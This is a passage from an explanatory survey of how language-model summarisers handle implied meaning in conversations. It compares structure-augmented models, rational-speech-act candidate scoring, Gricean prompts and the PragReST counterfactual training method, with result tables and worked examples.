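| Discourse and action graphs (Chen and Yang) | 45.15 → 46.07 | 3.90 → 4.19 | 4.29 |
| SICK++ (Kim and colleagues) | 52.50 → 53.73 | 3.48 → 3.81 | 3.96 |

The gains in human ratings are more impressive than the ROUGE gains because they closed most of the gap to human summaries. But the raters judged accuracy in general, and Chen and Yang's definition of accuracy emphasised attributing actions to the right people. Neither study counted how often the summaries recovered an implied meaning.

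### Whether larger models still need the help

All these gains come from versions of BART, and even among these, a stronger starting model could help more than added structure. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, their plain BART scored 52.50 on SAMSum, while Chen and Yang's model with graphs scored 50.70. Chen and Yang used a smaller version of BART, which probably explains the difference.

*Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?* (2025) provides some evidence from newer models. It added Abstract Meaning Representations, graphs of who did what to whom in a sentence, to the prompt. When the prompt had no examples, the similarity between Llama 3.1's SAMSum summaries and the reference summaries rose from 66% to 76%. With examples, the difference was too small to be sure of. Phi-3 and Mistral showed no similar gain, and Mistral was slightly better than Llama at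 this task anyway.

Added structure can help some language models, but the benefit seems to depend on the model and the prompt. These graphs represent literal meaning, so the result provides little evidence about implicature.

A developer also needs a way to produce the structure. *BeDiscovER* (2025) reports that language models still have difficulty generating a whole discourse graph from raw dialogue. The benchmark instead has them add links one utterance at a time. If a model has to draw its own graph first, it may misread Ben's reply then and carry the mistake into the summary.

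Adding missing background seems more promising for current systems, especially if it comes from the conversation itself. The search for missing evidence in *Don't Scroll Back*, for example, worked better than ordinary search. Unlike SICK, it adds text that a participant wrote and that a reader can check.

### Choosing a summary with a simulated reader

A system can also generate several summaries and choose the one most informative to a reader. The idea comes from the rational speech acts model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. The model expresses Grice's reasoning as probabilities by representing a listener who reasons about a speaker, who in turn reasons about a listener.

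Suppose Priya has paid either some or all of the invoices, and both are equally likely. She says that she has paid "some". The calculation goes as follows:

1. A literal listener gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, because "some" is true either way. If she had said "all", the listener would be certain.
2. A speaker who has paid all the invoices chooses words according to how well they inform this listener. "All" gives the right answer a probability of 1 and "some" gives it 1/2, so the speaker says "all" two thirds of the time and "some" one third. A speaker who has paid only some has to say "some".
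3. A listener who takes this into account gives "not all" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 3/4.

The implied "not all" has gone from an even chance to a fairly strong conclusion, although it is still cancelable.

Shen, Fried and colleagues (2019), in *Pragmatically Informative Text Generation*, apply this idea to summaries. An ordinary summariser proposes several candidates. A second model, trained in the opposite direction, then tries to recover the source from each one. The score is

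score(*o*) = *L*(*i* | *o*)^λ × *S*(*o* | *i*)^(1−λ),

where *i* is the source and *o* is a candidate summary. *S* is the probability that the summariser gives to the candidate, and *L* is the probability that the second model gives to the source after reading the candidate. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the second model counts.

This method discourages vague text. In a related task, the ordinary system described a restaurant, Fitzbillies, as a family-friendly coffee shop near the river. When the system had a listener, its output also included the restaurant's low prices, English food and customer rating of 5 out of 5.

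The gains on news summaries were small. ROUGE-1 rose from 40.88 to 41.23, while a combination of two ordinary summarisers scored 40.76. Shen and colleagues didn't test conversations. Their summariser also rewrote selected sentences one at a time, so the listener had to recover only that sentence, without any question it might have answered.

Conversations pose a more basic problem. The invented figures below compare two summaries of Ben's reply, with λ set to 1/2, so the score is the square root of *L* × *S*.

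| Summary | *S* | *L*, recovering Ben's words | Score | *L*, telling two dialogues apart | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ben says his sister's flight lands at six" | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| "Ben probably can't come because of his sister's flight" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.53 |

The ordinary summariser scores the interpreted summary higher, 0.30 to 0.20. But a listener who has to recover Ben's words does much better with the literal summary, so the method selects that one instead. The literal summary preserves what Ben said and leaves the reader to work out what he meant.

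The last two columns are based on another method from the same paper, which favours text that distinguishes the source from a "distractor". For news, Shen and colleagues used the previously selected sentence as the distractor and applied the method word by word. For Ben's reply, the distractor could be the version of the exchange in which Ana first mentions a surprise at the airport, which makes his reply mean yes.

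The literal summary fits both dialogues equally well, so the listener has only an even chance of picking the original. Suppose the summariser gives the interpreted summary a probability of 0.30 for the original dialogue and 0.02 for the other. The listener then picks the original with probability 0.30 / 0.32, or about 0.94, so the interpreted summary scores higher. This works only if the summariser already gives the interpreted summary different probabilities for the two dialogues. If it treats every mention of a flight as an excuse, the listener will repeat the mistake.

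Someone also has to supply the alternatives. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) use language models to propose them and fixed rules to combine the results. In one of their three studies, the system generates possible interpretations of a remark and assesses which of Grice's maxims the speaker seems to have broken. Across the studies, models were good at proposing alternatives but less reliable at judgements based on linguistic theory. A summariser built this way might therefore list the right reading of Ben's reply but choose another. The studies didn't include summaries.

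### Explaining Grice in the prompt

A much simpler approach is to explain a pragmatic theory to the model before it answers. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) tried this in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, using 520 multiple-choice questions from the PragMega test on deceit, indirect speech, irony, metaphor and broken maxims.

One prompt summarises Grice's account and the other summarises relevance theory. Both include an instruction for the model to write out its reasoning before it chooses an answer.

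| Model | Answer only | Step by step | Grice explained | Relevance theory explained | Grice named only | Invented theory named only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2% | 87.7% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 90.2% | 90.0% |
| Phi-4 | 78.1% | 77.5% | 87.7% | 86.7% | 79.6% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.7% | 69.6% | 79.6% | 75.0% | 72.3% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.6% | 69.4% | 77.1% | 77.9% | 72.3% | 73.7% |
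| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 61.2% | 66.0% | 68.3% | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.1% | 59.2% | 65.6% | 60.4% | 63.5% | 58.7% |

The explanation of Grice helped every model. GPT-4o's largest improvement was on irony, where it scored 69% when it gave only an answer, 86% when it reasoned step by step, and 92% with the explanation.

The last column comes from a control experiment. Sato and colleagues made up a theory in which the distance between two people determines what a remark means, so that anything said within 50 centimetres is a command. Merely naming this theory worked better than naming Grice for three of the six models. The name "Grice" therefore seems to matter little and may mainly prompt the model to think about how people use language. Explaining the invented theory in full did no better than 86.9% for GPT-4o and lowered Phi-4's score to 67.8%, so the content of the real explanations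 appears to matter.

The experiment tested only comprehension, and Sato and colleagues say they haven't shown that the prompts help with larger tasks such as dialogue. They also chose question categories that involve non-literal meaning. Their prompts, like the theory-of-mind prompts in *PILAPS*, might lead a summariser to find hidden meanings in ordinary remarks. The Gricean wording has a small advantage because it tells the model to look for an implicature when something doesn't fit, rather than to assume there is one.

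### Training on what a speaker could have said

*PragReST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to make such inferences without a special prompt. The method relies on counterfactual reasoning, which here means comparing what someone said with what they would probably have said if they had meant something else. If Ben had been free on Friday, he would probably have said yes, so the fact that he mentioned a flight instead makes "no" more likely.

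The model produces its own training material. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the process was as follows:

1. The model wrote about 6,000 short situations, each with a question and an answer about implied meaning. It then judged their quality and kept the better half.
2. It answered these questions with instructions to compare the speaker's words with alternatives. The researchers kept the 2,816 responses that the model judged correct and trained it on nearly all of them, with the instructions removed. The model thus had to learn to make the comparison unprompted.
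3. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model attempted the harder questions repeatedly and received a reward for answers that it judged correct.

In a check of 100 examples, the model's correctness judgments matched people's 80% of the time. The next table shows the results for this model and for a control trained the same way but with general instructions instead of counterfactual ones. "Yes/no replies" is the test by Ruis and colleagues. MetoQA tests whether a model can tell what a phrase stands for, as when "the White House" means the president.

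| Test | Original model | Control training | PragReST | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PragMega | 81.7% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Yes/no replies | 82.7% | 84.3% | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| MetoQA | 71.8% | 76.2% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

PragReST gained 5.5 points on average, but the control gained 3.0, so more than half of the improvement came simply from practising on this kind of question. The PragMega scores are consistent with a test of 169 questions, so the gain there would be only seven questions. However, three separate training runs gave similar results, and the method also helped two other models, Gemma-4-E4B and GPT-OSS-20B.

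Park and colleagues also had a language model classify the wrong answers on PragMega. Cases of missed intent fell from 40 to 22 and literal readings from 30 to 15, but unsupported inferences did not fall. If the same happened in summaries, a model would be less likely to repeat Ben's remark about the flight without interpreting it, but just as likely to call Johnny the couple's son.

This is also a comprehension study. In the test closest to summarising, models explain an implied meaning in their own words. GPT-4.1 rated the trained model's explanation better than the original model's in 67.4% of the comparisons in which it chose a winner. The models are still told that there is an implied meaning to explain.

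### Choices in the product

A developer can tell the model who will read the summary and why, which doesn't require the model to interpret people any better. After the ticket-shop meeting, Tom mainly needs to know that the date he was going to publish has changed to 17 March. A colleague who missed the meeting also needs to know that the bank caused the delay. *Controllable Neural Dialogue Summarization with Personal Named Entity Planning* (2021) offers a narrower form of control, in which a chosen set of names determines whom the summary is about. A summary about Tom may still leave out what he needs to know.

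A summary format can also show uncertainty. Meeting notes could mark each item as decided, proposed or open, in line with Da Silva and Gama's recommendation for software decisions. Ebert and colleagues' instruction to mark missing details suggests that allowing a model to leave gaps can help, at least with written booking conversations. But the model still has to choose the correct label, and a model that treats fair guesses as near certainties will still put some proposals under "decided".

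Links from the summary to the transcript let readers check an interpretation. Implied meaning often needs more than one link. "Ben probably can't come" should link to Ana's question as well as Ben's reply, and the new opening date for the ticket shop needs links to both of Priya's remarks. If a reader follows the link for "their son Johnny" and finds only a request to pick him up, they can see that "son" is a guess. But links help only people who open them, and a link to Ben's first reply could make a wrong summary look well supported if he later mentioned the taxi.

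The system can also ask the speakers what they meant, which restores some of the grounding that Clark describes. The meeting assistant from He et al. does something similar by letting participants correct a running summary. But asking takes up people's time, and the models in the block-building game were poor at choosing when to ask.

The earlier examples of Johnny and the diabetes diagnosis illustrate when asking a question is worthwhile. Both inferences had a 0.9 chance of being correct, and stating a correct one was worth 1. Suppose that asking carries a penalty of 0.5 and always gets a correct answer, and that the summary omits the inference if the answer is no. Asking then has an expected gain of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.40. That is slightly better than hedging the diagnosis (0.34) but much worse than stating that Johnny is the couple's son (0.80). If the penalty were more than 0.56, hedging the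 diagnosis would be better than asking.

The effort of answering depends on when the question is asked. On the day of the chat, Ben can answer "So you're not coming on Friday?" in one word. Three weeks later, he may have to reread the conversation first, and his answer comes too late to affect the setup because the chairs are already out.
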